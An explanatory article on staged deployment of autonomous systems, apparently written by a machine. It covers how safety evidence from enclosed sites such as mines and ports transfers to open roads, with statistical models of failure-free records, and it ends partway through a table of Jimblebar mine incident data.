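# Staged deployment of autonomous systems, from enclosed sites to open settings

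## What staged deployment is and what it assumes

Staged deployment means putting a system to work in a restricted setting first, then widening the setting as evidence of its safety builds up. Engineers have long deployed autonomous machines this way, and some companies now take a similar approach to releasing AI agents (AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps, with little human direction). The practice assumes that a system that ran safely in one setting will run safely in another.

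A driverless haul truck on a closed mine road and a robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself) at a city junction both have to steer, brake and avoid obstacles with nobody at the wheel. But the mining company controls the truck's road. It writes the traffic rules, restricts access, maps the repetitive routes in detail and can train its workers to follow rules that suit the trucks, as Nordqvist explains in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026). The robotaxi company controls little besides its car. Pedestrians, cyclists, roadworks and fire engines can appear at the junction whether or not the company has prepared for them.

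In an enclosed setting, such as a mine, the operator controls who enters, what rules apply and how the ground (or, for an AI agent, the software environment) is laid out. In an open setting, such as a road junction, the system meets people, rules and conditions that its operator does not control.

### From guided tractors to driverless taxis

Driverless vehicles started indoors. In the United States, the inventor Mac Barrett converted a towing tractor to steer itself along an overhead wire. SAE International dates this to 1953, and Robotics 24/7's *Let's remember Mac Barrett, father of the AGV* dates it to 1954. *History of Automated Guided Vehicle Systems* (Ullrich and Albrecht, 2023) puts the start in the mid-1950s. According to a short history from Texas A&M University, the first such vehicle pulled a trailer around a grocery warehouse, and by 1973 Volvo was running 280 computer-controlled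 ones at its factory in Kalmar, Sweden.

Container ports followed. ECT, a terminal operator in Rotterdam, opened what it describes as the world's first automated terminal on 25 June 1993, with guided vehicles on the quay and automatic cranes in the container stacks. Its engineers had gone to see the guided vehicles in a Mercedes factory, but those were not designed to carry 30 to 40 tonnes outdoors in salt air, so ECT commissioned its own. It brought the equipment into service in stages. In the summer of 1988 the engineers tested one vehicle and one crane separately on a test site, and later they ran the two together. In late 1992 they brought in the first test ships, which exposed many software faults. The engineers rejected the first vehicle because its positioning was too imprecise, and they found that a passing seagull could stop a vehicle because its sensors registered the bird as a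 person.

The equipment maker Komatsu began trials of driverless haulage at a Chilean copper mine in 2005 and started the first commercial service there, with the mining company Codelco, in January 2008, according to Komatsu's *Autonomous Haulage System*. Rio Tinto followed at an Australian iron ore mine late that year, and now directs its trucks from Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away (Robotics and Automation News, 2018). Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in April 2026.

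Public roads came last. California passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in San Francisco and a growing number of other cities. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems only in June 2026, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true.

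Staged deployment in the strict sense requires the same system, or a close descendant of it, to move from one setting to the next. The progression from the warehouse to the street mostly did not happen this way, because engineers built new machines for each new setting. ECT, for example, took an idea from the Mercedes factory, but the safety record of the factory's vehicles applied only to those vehicles.

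### What the designers promise

Makers of automated vehicles specify the places, speeds, weather and traffic in which each system is meant to work. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, also covers limits on the time of day and road features that must be present or absent. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one particular neighborhood in good weather.

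ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sets out a six-level scale, usually known as the SAE levels. A level 4 system does all the driving within its operational design domain and, if something fails or the vehicle leaves that domain, brings the vehicle to a safe stop without needing a person. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle in a city center develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. The scale covers only roads that the public can use, so a haul truck on a closed mine site has, strictly speaking, no SAE level.

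A setting can be open even when the operational design domain is narrow. A robotaxi company may confine its cars to a few dry, well-mapped streets, but anyone can still step off the curb. A mining company can rebuild a bend or crossing that its trucks handle badly, an option the robotaxi company lacks.

### The two jobs of a stage

A stage can limit the harm of early mistakes and produce evidence for the next stage. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes an approach that does both. Operators begin on a small scale because they have reasonable confidence that the system is safe enough for that much use. Each period of operation without an accident then supports a somewhat larger one. If the confidence is misplaced, a few vehicles can do less damage than a full fleet.

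But limiting harm does not guarantee useful evidence, and sometimes makes it harder to gather, because the easiest way to contain a danger is to keep it out of the trial. A company that tests only in summer will avoid skids on ice but learn nothing about driving on it. Bishop and colleagues use the same example to explain that any statistical forecast of this kind requires past and future operating situations to have the same distribution in every respect that could affect whether an accident happens.

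That distribution is the scenario mix, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in a setting. Two settings can contain the same situations at very different rates. For example, a person on foot might be in front of the vehicle once a year on a haul road but constantly downtown. One test vehicle in a small trial also cannot sample all the regions where the future fleet will drive, so shrinking a stage makes it less informative as well as safer.

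Staging also assumes that the system stays the same, or at least gets no worse. Bishop and colleagues think this may well hold in factories and mines, where engineers traditionally avoid changing anything critical to safety once they have verified it. But developers of road vehicles upgrade their software often. Each upgrade makes the earlier record weaker evidence that the system is safe, unless the developer can show convincingly that the change did not reduce safety.

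California's rules show how one regulator handles these problems. Under regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026, a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for permission to deploy commercially, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Each step ends in a gate, a decision point with stated evidence needed to move to the next stage and stated grounds for going back. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker of an ordinary car must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles before deployment. These miles must be driven on public roads and throughout the intended operational design domain, so miles from a mine or a private track do not count. Makers of heavy trucks need far more miles but may count some driven in other states, if those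 were on public roads in the same or a comparable domain.

The DMV thus accepts some transfer, the use of evidence from one setting to support a claim about another, but only between public roads that resemble each other. Fifty thousand miles is far too few to measure the rate of fatal crashes, and is better understood as a check that the vehicle has encountered the ordinary conditions of its domain. Enclosed testing is still part of the wider argument for safety, since the new UN regulations call for simulation and track testing alongside trials on real roads. They also require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles after release. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that under the draft rules, manufacturers must use what they learn in service to revise their account of the hazards. California's DMV may also scale back a deployment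 when public safety requires it, by restricting a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which it operates, according to the trucking news site CDLLife.

### How settings differ

At least six differences between settings affect how far evidence from one applies to another. The most obvious is who can enter. Mine operators admit people they have trained, while anyone can walk onto a street, including children and people who are drunk or lost.

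The operator of an enclosed site can also set its own rules. A mining company, for example, can change the right of way at a crossing to suit its trucks. Joan Rijsenbrij, who managed the construction of the Rotterdam terminal, recalled that improvisation had been common in the port but that an automated system left no room for it, since everything had to be clear in advance. ECT could require people to work that way on its own quay. On public roads, the authorities make the rules and can change them at short notice. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, emergency officials can order a company's whole fleet to leave or avoid an area.

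Settings also differ in how varied they are. Haul trucks repeat a few routes between loading and dumping points, so one month of work may include most of the situations that will come up in the next. City driving involves many kinds of rare events, and a company can drive for a long time without encountering many of them.

The consequences of an error, and the chance of undoing it, also vary. If a warehouse vehicle drops a box, someone can put it right in minutes, but nobody can undo a fatal collision. Even the safe stop that defines level 4 has different effects in different places. A haul truck that halts on its road delays some ore, whereas a robotaxi that halts in a narrow street may delay an ambulance. California asks applicants to report every time a level 4 vehicle became immobilized in the past year.

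In some settings, people may deliberately interfere with autonomous systems. On a street, anyone who dislikes robotaxis or is bored can stand in front of one. A fence around an enclosed site keeps such people away from a haul truck, but it doesn't stop anyone from breaking into the radio network or control software.

The last factor is how fast help arrives. A mine can keep trained staff on site, even if the person monitoring the trucks is far away and responsible for many of them. Nordqvist reports that CiDi, a Chinese supplier of driverless mining vehicles, puts the number at around 100 trucks per operator. In California, robotaxi companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, but the car may still be in a firefighter's way after someone answers.

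Vehicles on enclosed sites can still be dangerous. Komatsu's largest driverless trucks carry 290 tonnes on fenced sites and could kill anyone in their path. In July 2026 CiDi was planning to add vehicles that transport explosives. Bishop and colleagues note that vehicles carrying dangerous material inside a chemical plant may need an extreme level of safety despite their simple surroundings. Conversely, some vehicles on open roads pose less risk than others. California asks for 10,000 test miles instead of 50,000 for vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour. For heavy trucks, it asks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. All three kinds of vehicle drive on open roads, and they differ mostly in how much damage they can do.

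### Two readings of a clean record

By 2021, mining companies had used Komatsu's system commercially for more than a decade with no reported injuries attributed to it, according to the trade magazine International Mining (2021). This is a failure-free record, an amount of operation during which nobody saw a failure of the kind counted. Because this record counts only injuries attributed to the system, it might leave out an injury that investigators attributed to a worker's mistake.

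Such a record has two possible explanations. The machine may be safe by itself, in which case the record is good evidence wherever the machine goes. Or it may be safe only in combination with its site protections, which are the fences, access rules, road layout, radio links and trained staff that keep a site safe apart from the machine's own abilities. The record is then much weaker evidence once the machine leaves the site.

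More miles on an enclosed site will not settle whether a vehicle is safe in an open one. If a fence keeps everyone off the road, a truck that is poor at detecting people will injure nobody, just like a truck with perfect detection, and ten more years of driving there will not show which is which. The seagulls in Rotterdam are a small example. On a quay without pedestrians, a vehicle that mistakes a gull for a person loses a little time and hurts no one. ECT solved the problem by delaying the stop signal by a few milliseconds, which was sensible for that quay. But a long record without injuries there would reveal very little about whether the vehicle could tell people from birds.

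When a protection fails, for example because a worker walks where nobody should be or a radio link drops, the machine has to cope alone. These moments are more informative than normal operation, but a well-run site has few of them.

The answer may also differ from one ability to another. Years of braking on steep haul roads are decent evidence about a vehicle's brakes, but hardly any about how it predicts what a cyclist will do. A mining company may not care which reading is right, since it only needs a safe mine. The distinction matters when someone cites the mine's record to support using a machine on a public road.

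The ambiguity remains when the trial moves to a public road. While a safety driver is ready to take over, a clean record reflects both the car and the driver. Only driving without a safety driver begins to show what the car can do by itself.

The evidence on how far such records transfer comes from statistical theory, the safety records of enclosed sites, and vehicles that moved from private sites to public streets. It also comes from the spread of robotaxis from city to city, cases in which early success misled people, and trials of AI agents confined by software.

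## What a safe record proves, in statistics

A simple calculation turns a failure-free record into an upper limit on how often a system fails. It is most reliable when future conditions resemble past ones, as when a machine keeps doing the same job in the same place.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n trials, such as miles, trips or deliveries, without a failure. Assume that every trial has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and that the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of one safe trial is then 1 − p, and the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

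If p were high, a long clean run would be surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so they look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about 3 trials per 1,000.

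The true rate may be far below this limit. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of test runs this long would have no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the system before the test. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier than this, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within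 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Less serious events are easier to study because they happen more often. Drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same rule about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches them. Targets for restricted sites may be looser still. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an industrial or farm vehicle required to fail less than once in 1,000 miles. Under the rule, showing this takes only 3,000 miles without a failure, which a busy haul truck could cover in a few weeks. A mining company can therefore show that its vehicles meet the target for its own site long before anyone could show the equivalent for a city.

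In December 2025, Derek Jones objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that the 400-year figure was silly because it assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it to operate on a mass scale. A company can collect the miles by deploying a large fleet, as Waymo has begun to do with its robotaxis, but this exposes the public to the risk before the cars have been shown to be safe enough.

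Strigini had made a similar argument three decades earlier. At the time, regulators wanted certain aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean test could give to an observer who started with no opinion about the software. They found that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

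t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without a failure therefore has an even chance of running just as long again without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to test the software for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less over time, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent errors first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test lasting a few years would miss most of these.

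Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. They also corrected readers who had taken it to mean that engineers could never prove a failure rate below some fixed number. The rate engineers can prove depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. If they cannot prove a low enough rate, authorities might openly set a less strict requirement for the system's early life, as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A regulator does something close to this when it allows a small first stage.

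### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Before engineers deploy a driverless truck, they test its parts, run simulations and check its code, which gives them some confidence that it works. Bishop and colleagues built a model that combines this prior confidence with a clean operating record.

The model starts with Pp, the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no design faults that could cause a mishap. In the model, which leaves out physical breakdowns and reckless driving by other people, a system without such faults never causes a mishap. With probability 1 − Pp, the system has such faults and will eventually cause one. Nobody knows how often those faults would cause mishaps, but the engineers don't have to estimate that rate.

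Instead, the model uses whichever failure rate for the faulty system gives the lowest chance of a safe future, given the safe record so far. A fault that strikes often would probably have appeared already, while a very rare one probably won't appear for some time. The most dangerous fault is rare enough not to have appeared yet but frequent enough to strike soon.

The last step is to choose a level of confidence and find how much future operation it covers. Bishop and colleagues express this as k times the past operation and call it the confidence horizon.

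Take Pp = 0.9 and k = 5, and suppose a mine has run its trucks for one year without a mishap. The question is how likely the next five years are to be clean too. In the worst case, a faulty system would have had about a 69% chance of getting through the first year. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Before the trial, there was a 90% chance that the system had no faults. There was also a 6.9% chance (10% × 69%) that it had faults but would get through the year anyway.
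- These add up to a 96.9% chance of a clean year. Once the year has in fact been clean, the chance that the system is faulty is 6.9 / 96.9, or about 7.1%.
- A faulty system has about a 16% chance of surviving five more years (0.69 multiplied by itself five times), and so an 84% chance of a mishap.
- The overall chance of a mishap is therefore 7.1% × 84%, or about 6%, which leaves about 94% confidence in five more safe years.

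The engineers had most of this confidence before the clean year began. Bishop and colleagues write that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". In this worst case, the clean year raised the probability that the system has no faults only from 90% to about 93%. If the engineers had started with 50% confidence, the same year would have supported only about 65% confidence in the next five years.

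Prior confidence can also be badly wrong, as it was for the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

The horizon covers an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and each one works equally hard. The number of vehicles in service rises in proportion to time, t, so the total operation so far rises in proportion to t². At the end of the horizon, the total will be k + 1 times what it is now, which means that the time since production began will have grown by a factor of √(k + 1). The horizon in calendar time is therefore

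(√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, this is about 1.45, so one year without a mishap covers about the next year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. The figures below, from Bishop and colleagues, show how much prior confidence an operator needs to be 95% sure of no mishap.

| Future operation covered, as a multiple of past operation (k) | Calendar time covered with a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of past time | Prior confidence needed (Pp) |
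|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 93% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

To be 95% sure that a system will stay safe for a period 100 times longer than its record, an operator has to be about 95% sure before starting, because the record adds almost nothing. The record contributes much more when the next step is short. This supports expanding in small stages, since each stage requires extrapolating only a little beyond the evidence.

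The model can also help an operator decide how quickly to expand. In one example, a company runs 5 vehicles at a protected site for two years and then adds 10 a month. Its horizon drops to 10 months when the expansion begins. If the company adds only 3 a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months, which gives the company more time to notice a problem and react before its confidence is no longer justified.

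### Why the model suits a mine better than a mass-market car

Bishop and colleagues contrast two extremes. One is a small fleet that does a well-understood job in a protected place, such as heavy trucks in an open-pit mine or cranes that move themselves around a factory. The other is cars meant for sale to millions of people, for use on any public road.

At the protected site, a simple safety monitor might be enough to prevent mishaps, for example by detecting a fixed obstacle and braking if the vehicle approached too fast. Engineers might be able to check such a device thoroughly enough to justify a high Pp. After a fairly short clean record, they could then become confident in the vehicles' safety over their whole working life.

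A mass-market car depends heavily on machine learning and faces dangers that no simple monitor can detect. It also has to balance caution against getting people to their destinations in a reasonable time. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that such a car is free of faults. For early road tests, they use the weaker belief that its accident rate is probably very low.

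In their example, a company is 80% confident that its car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometers, and wants to be 90% confident that the test will pass without a mishap. The model then gives k = 3, so the company can run one car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. By then it has 13 clean vehicle-months, enough to justify about another 4.3 months with nine cars. The approximation works for the first 100 vehicle-months or so. Beyond that, the small accident rate the company assumed starts to matter, and even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have a mishap. The model cannot handle a mishap, since a single one removes all the confidence built up so far.

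Everything so far depends on past and future operating situations having the same distribution. This may be nearly true for a mine that keeps running the same trucks on the same routes, but it is no longer true once the company takes its trucks out of the mine.

### When the scenario mix changes

Suppose a driverless vehicle fails once in 10 million ordinary situations, but once in every 1,000 encounters with people who have not been trained to keep out of its way. Such encounters make up 1 in 100,000 situations on an enclosed site and 1 in 100 on open streets. The vehicle and its software are identical in both places.

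| In a million situations | Enclosed site | Open streets |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with an uncontrolled person | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures in ordinary situations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected failures in meetings | 0.01 | 10.00 |
| Expected failures in total | 0.11 | 10.10 |

The failure rate rises about 92-fold, although the vehicle has not changed. The vehicle would have about a 90% chance of getting through a million situations on the enclosed site without a failure. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 3 failures per million, which is correct for the site, but the true rate on the streets is more than three times that limit.

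A second vehicle that handles people perfectly but is otherwise the same would complete the enclosed million without a failure about 90.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the first vehicle. The clean record is therefore almost useless for telling the two apart, though the second is about 100 times safer on the street.

Counting the two kinds of situation separately would be better, but the enclosed million includes only about 10 meetings with uncontrolled people. Ten meetings without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the vehicle fails in fewer than about 26% of such meetings. (The 3/n shortcut is less accurate for so few trials.) On the streets, where there are 10,000 meetings per million situations, the vehicle could therefore still fail up to about 2,600 times per million. To lower the limit to 1 failure in 1,000 meetings, the operator would need about 3,000 meetings without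 a failure, which would take 300 million situations on the enclosed site or 300,000 on open streets.

In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) divides driving into operating conditions, such as light traffic or heavy rain, and estimates the accident rate in each. He then multiplies each rate by how often that condition occurs and adds up the results to get the overall rate. Popov points out that a safety claim based on one mix of conditions can fail when the mix changes, even if the car stays within its operational design domain.

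In a later talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Popov showed that predicted risk can rise even without accidents. In one of his invented examples, a car is expected to spend about 10% of its miles in the most dangerous of five conditions. It then drives 100 miles without an accident, 45 of them in that condition. Each condition now looks slightly safer, but the car evidently spends far more of its miles in the most dangerous one than expected, so its predicted accident risk rises from about 0.23% to 0.30% per mile. A method that counted only total accident-free miles would have shown a lower risk.

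Popov also uses this to criticize the pessimistic models of Bishop, Strigini and others. He argues that because they treat all miles alike, they can be slightly too optimistic when there are no accidents. When his invented fleet had two accidents in 500 miles, their predictions became so pessimistic that he considered them useless. His own approach needs more data, because the condition in which each mile was driven has to be recorded. In his 2025 work he used made-up examples because the accident databases he examined in three countries did not contain enough detail.

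Researchers in causal inference face a more general version of the problem when they want to apply an experiment's results to a different group of people. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2014), worked out when this is possible. Suppose a treatment has been tried in Los Angeles and a doctor wants to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, the doctor can average the effects for each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by New York's mix of ages. Pearl and Bareinboim call a result transportable if such a calculation gives the right answer. They use causal diagrams, marked to show where the two populations may differ, to work out whether a valid formula exists and what data it requires.

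The same method applies to vehicles. A company could measure the failure rate in each kind of situation on the enclosed site, then average these rates, weighting each by how often that situation occurs on the street. Popov suggests this kind of calculation for a company considering a new area. But it only works if two conditions hold. First, every kind of situation on the street must also occur on the site, often enough for the company to measure the failure rate. For example, a company can't measure the failure rate around cyclists at a mine that has none.

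Second, the failure rate in each kind of situation must be the same in both places. This is hard to check because one label can cover very different situations. A "person on the road" at a mine is usually an adult in a reflective vest who has been taught how the trucks behave, while on a street it may be a child chasing a ball. The site's protections affect how an encounter unfolds as well as how often it happens.

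### When the new setting is probably no worse

Sometimes a company doesn't know the rates in detail but has good reason to think the new setting is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues studied how much of a safety record can carry over in this case, using the example of a car that drives in city A without a fatal crash and then moves to city B.

In city A alone, the number of test miles needed depends heavily on prior confidence. If engineers are 90% confident that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers, they need about 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start with 10% confidence, they need 476 million.

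Suppose the car has completed the 69 million miles in city A, and the engineers want to make the same claim about city B. If they are certain that B is no worse than A, the car needs no more miles. If they are 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more. If they are 80% certain, it needs about 170 million, far more than it needed in city A.

Driving in A can never rule out the possibility that A is easy and B is dangerous, so the engineers have to drive in B to settle even a small doubt of this kind. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in A increase the number needed in B, because an extremely long record begins to suggest that A is exceptionally safe. In the most pessimistic case that fits the engineers' beliefs, B is dangerous when A is exceptionally safe. Zhao and colleagues describe such a record as "too good to be true". They acknowledge that 170 million looks paradoxical, and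 explain that the engineers had a direct reason to trust the car in A but trust it in B only by comparison.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies similar mathematics to a change of season. The paper considers what a hypothetical car's driving in one city during autumn and winter implies for spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the total in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones.

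The model requires three beliefs. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 situations in winter, and has the same confidence about summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that the failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter. Only this last belief, the "no worse than" constraint, allows winter driving to count as evidence about summer. Many sets of more detailed beliefs would fit all three statements, and the model uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim, which here is that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer situations.

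They report 84.4% confidence in the claim from 200 clean summer situations and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it to about 89.9%. In their calculations, those winter situations add as much confidence as about 120 more summer ones would. The benefit levels off, so further winter driving adds almost nothing.

The starting figure of 84.4% seems a little too high to be a guaranteed minimum. If the summer failure rate has an 80% chance of being 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance of being just over 1 in 1,000, all three of the assessor's beliefs can hold, but the confidence is about 82.7%. The general pattern is still reasonable, because the winter record can help only through an uncertain comparison.

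The eight-to-one ratio also describes a favorable move, in which the same car goes from harder conditions to easier ones in the same city. A vehicle that leaves an enclosed site usually goes from easier conditions to harder ones. In the invented example above, meetings with uncontrolled people become 1,000 times more common. An assessor who compared a fenced mine with a city street would have little reason to think the street was no worse, and would probably be confident that it was worse.

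Zhao and colleagues' method has a cutoff for such cases. If the engineers are 90% confident that the vehicle meets its safety goal in the first setting, they must be more than 10% confident that the second setting is no worse. Otherwise the method guarantees no confidence about the second setting, however long the clean record. The truck may still be safe on the street, but showing this would take evidence other than its record at the mine.

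Some enclosed sites, however, are harder than the road in particular ways, such as being steeper or dustier. A developer could also create difficult conditions on purpose. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* describes testing a vehicle in demanding surroundings, real or simulated, in order to deploy it in milder ones. This is the reverse of ordinary staged deployment, and it fits the "no worse than" constraint much better. A developer could learn more about city driving from a test track where actors step out in front of the car every few minutes than from years on an empty haul road, provided the actors behave like real pedestrians.

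### Koopman's objection to phased deployment

In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argued against trying to establish safety by accumulating clean miles on public roads, because this exposes other road users to undue risk. He made the same objection to arguments that start from a belief that the system is "probably perfect", which is essentially the role of Pp in Bishop and colleagues' model. He also objected on these grounds to releasing software updates through phased deployment.

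Koopman proposed building up the safety case instead. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A company would then expand because it had stronger reasons to expect safety, and a lack of crashes so far would not be enough.

The disagreement is partly about who bears the risk of a mistake. The worked example above allows a 6% chance of a mishap over the next five years. A mine operator may be able to accept this risk on behalf of trained workers who know about the trucks. On a public road, much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Bishop and colleagues' model gives the size of the risk under its assumptions, but someone else has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

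What a safe record proves also depends on whether the statistical assumptions hold. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, wrote that every software update and every change in the operating environment could invalidate earlier experience. He added that an overall accident rate can hide problems that matter to the public, such as negligent driving or a shift of risk between groups.

Bishop and colleagues concede much of this, since they expect their assumption of an unchanging system to hold for mass-market cars only for short periods between upgrades. They also want the prior confidence to come from verification work that others can examine. They present their model as a way to add operating experience to the kind of safety argument Koopman supports.

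Koopman's objection therefore has limited force for an unchanged fleet at an enclosed site. It is much stronger against a company that uses the site's record to justify driving on public roads. The mix of situations is different there, and the simple monitor that made a high Pp believable at the site can no longer handle all the dangers. The first stage on the road needs a new argument for its starting confidence and a new clean record.

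Strigini agreed in 2025 that the assumption of an unchanging world is "normally wrong", but he finds the calculations useful as a check on exaggerated claims. They show how much a record could prove if all of it were relevant. If a company has completed 1 million clean trips at a port, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 3 failures per million trips, even at that port. A company that cites those trips alone as proof of a lower failure rate on city streets is claiming too much, even if the streets are no different from the port.

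## Safety records of driverless trucks in mines

In July 2026, surface mines had 5,684 haul trucks that either ran without drivers or were only ready for autonomy, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). Of these, 3,843 were in China.

Most of the detailed evidence about the safety of driverless haul trucks comes from Australia, which had 706 of the world's 1,070 in 2022. For *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) looked for incident records around the world for NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, and found detailed ones only in Australia. Two-thirds of the trucks in GlobalData's count are now in China, and the two makers with the most trucks, Tonly and LGMG, are Chinese. The Australian records are therefore at best indirect evidence about the safety of most driverless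 trucks now in use.

### How driverless haulage works

Staff survey the mine to build a digital model and lay out lanes in it, and a control system assigns each driverless haul truck a route along those lanes. The system also reserves the stretch of road just ahead of each truck, known as its permission line, and no other driverless truck can enter that stretch until the first one has cleared it. People in a control room supervise the fleet, and one controller described looking after about 25 trucks.

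Many vehicles in the same area still have drivers, including bulldozers, graders, pickups and the water carts that spray the roads to keep dust down. These vehicles broadcast their positions by radio and have a screen that shows nearby trucks and their permission lines. The control system also projects a safety bubble around each vehicle. If the bubble crosses a truck's permission line, the truck brakes. A vehicle without this equipment may enter only with an escort that has it.

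Laser scanners and radar on the truck scan for anything missing from the digital model. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports that the trucks at one mine could not tell a tumbleweed from a road divider or from a vehicle that lacked the radio equipment. They also could not detect that a road was wet, so staff had to lower speed limits when it rained. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that driverless trucks' obstacle detection does not work well in reverse.

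If a truck loses its radio link, it stops immediately.

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends that mines separate driverless trucks from crewed vehicles where possible, control who enters the area, and consider building separate roads for light vehicles. Under the code, parts that fail should leave the system in a safe state, workers need training before they enter the area, and managers need a formal process for approving any change to the roads, the software or the working procedures. The code also recommends a form of staged deployment within the mine, starting "simple and small" and building up capacity gradually.

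Companies can depart from the code if they meet the same safety standard another way, but courts may use the code as evidence of what a company should have known. The iron ore company Fortescue told Australia's Mining Monthly that it admits only specially fitted vehicles and trained staff to its driverless zones (*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*).

### Three safety figures for one mine

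Jimblebar, an iron ore mine that BHP runs in Western Australia, changed over from crewed to driverless trucks in the years up to November 2017. Three published figures give very different impressions of what this did for safety:

- BHP's Brandon Craig told investors in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's non-autonomous mines, as AMSJ reported in *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*.
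- The rate of haul truck incidents at Jimblebar fell by more than 90% over the changeover, according to Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a white paper for the Australian coal industry.
- Pascoe and colleagues, whose data the white paper cites for that fall, found 866 incidents per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for crewed ones, a difference of only about 10%.

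The figures differ mainly because they are based on different comparisons. BHP counted only collisions, and compared one mine with others that may have had different roads, traffic and management. The 90% figure is the fall in the whole site's incident rate, from 589 per million truck hours in the 2014 financial year to 51 in 2018. That rate covers crewed and driverless trucks together, and it rose to 858 in 2015 before falling. The 10% figure comes from comparing the two kinds of truck at the same mine over the whole period.

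Pascoe and colleagues classified 998 haul truck incidents from the mine's incident database, 566 with crewed trucks and 432 with driverless ones. Their rates imply about 585,000 crewed hours and 499,000 driverless hours. Incidents per hour are a more useful comparison than the totals.

| Kind of incident at Jimblebar | Crewed trucks: number (per million hours) | Driverless trucks: number (per million hours) |
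|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 (968) | 432 (866) |
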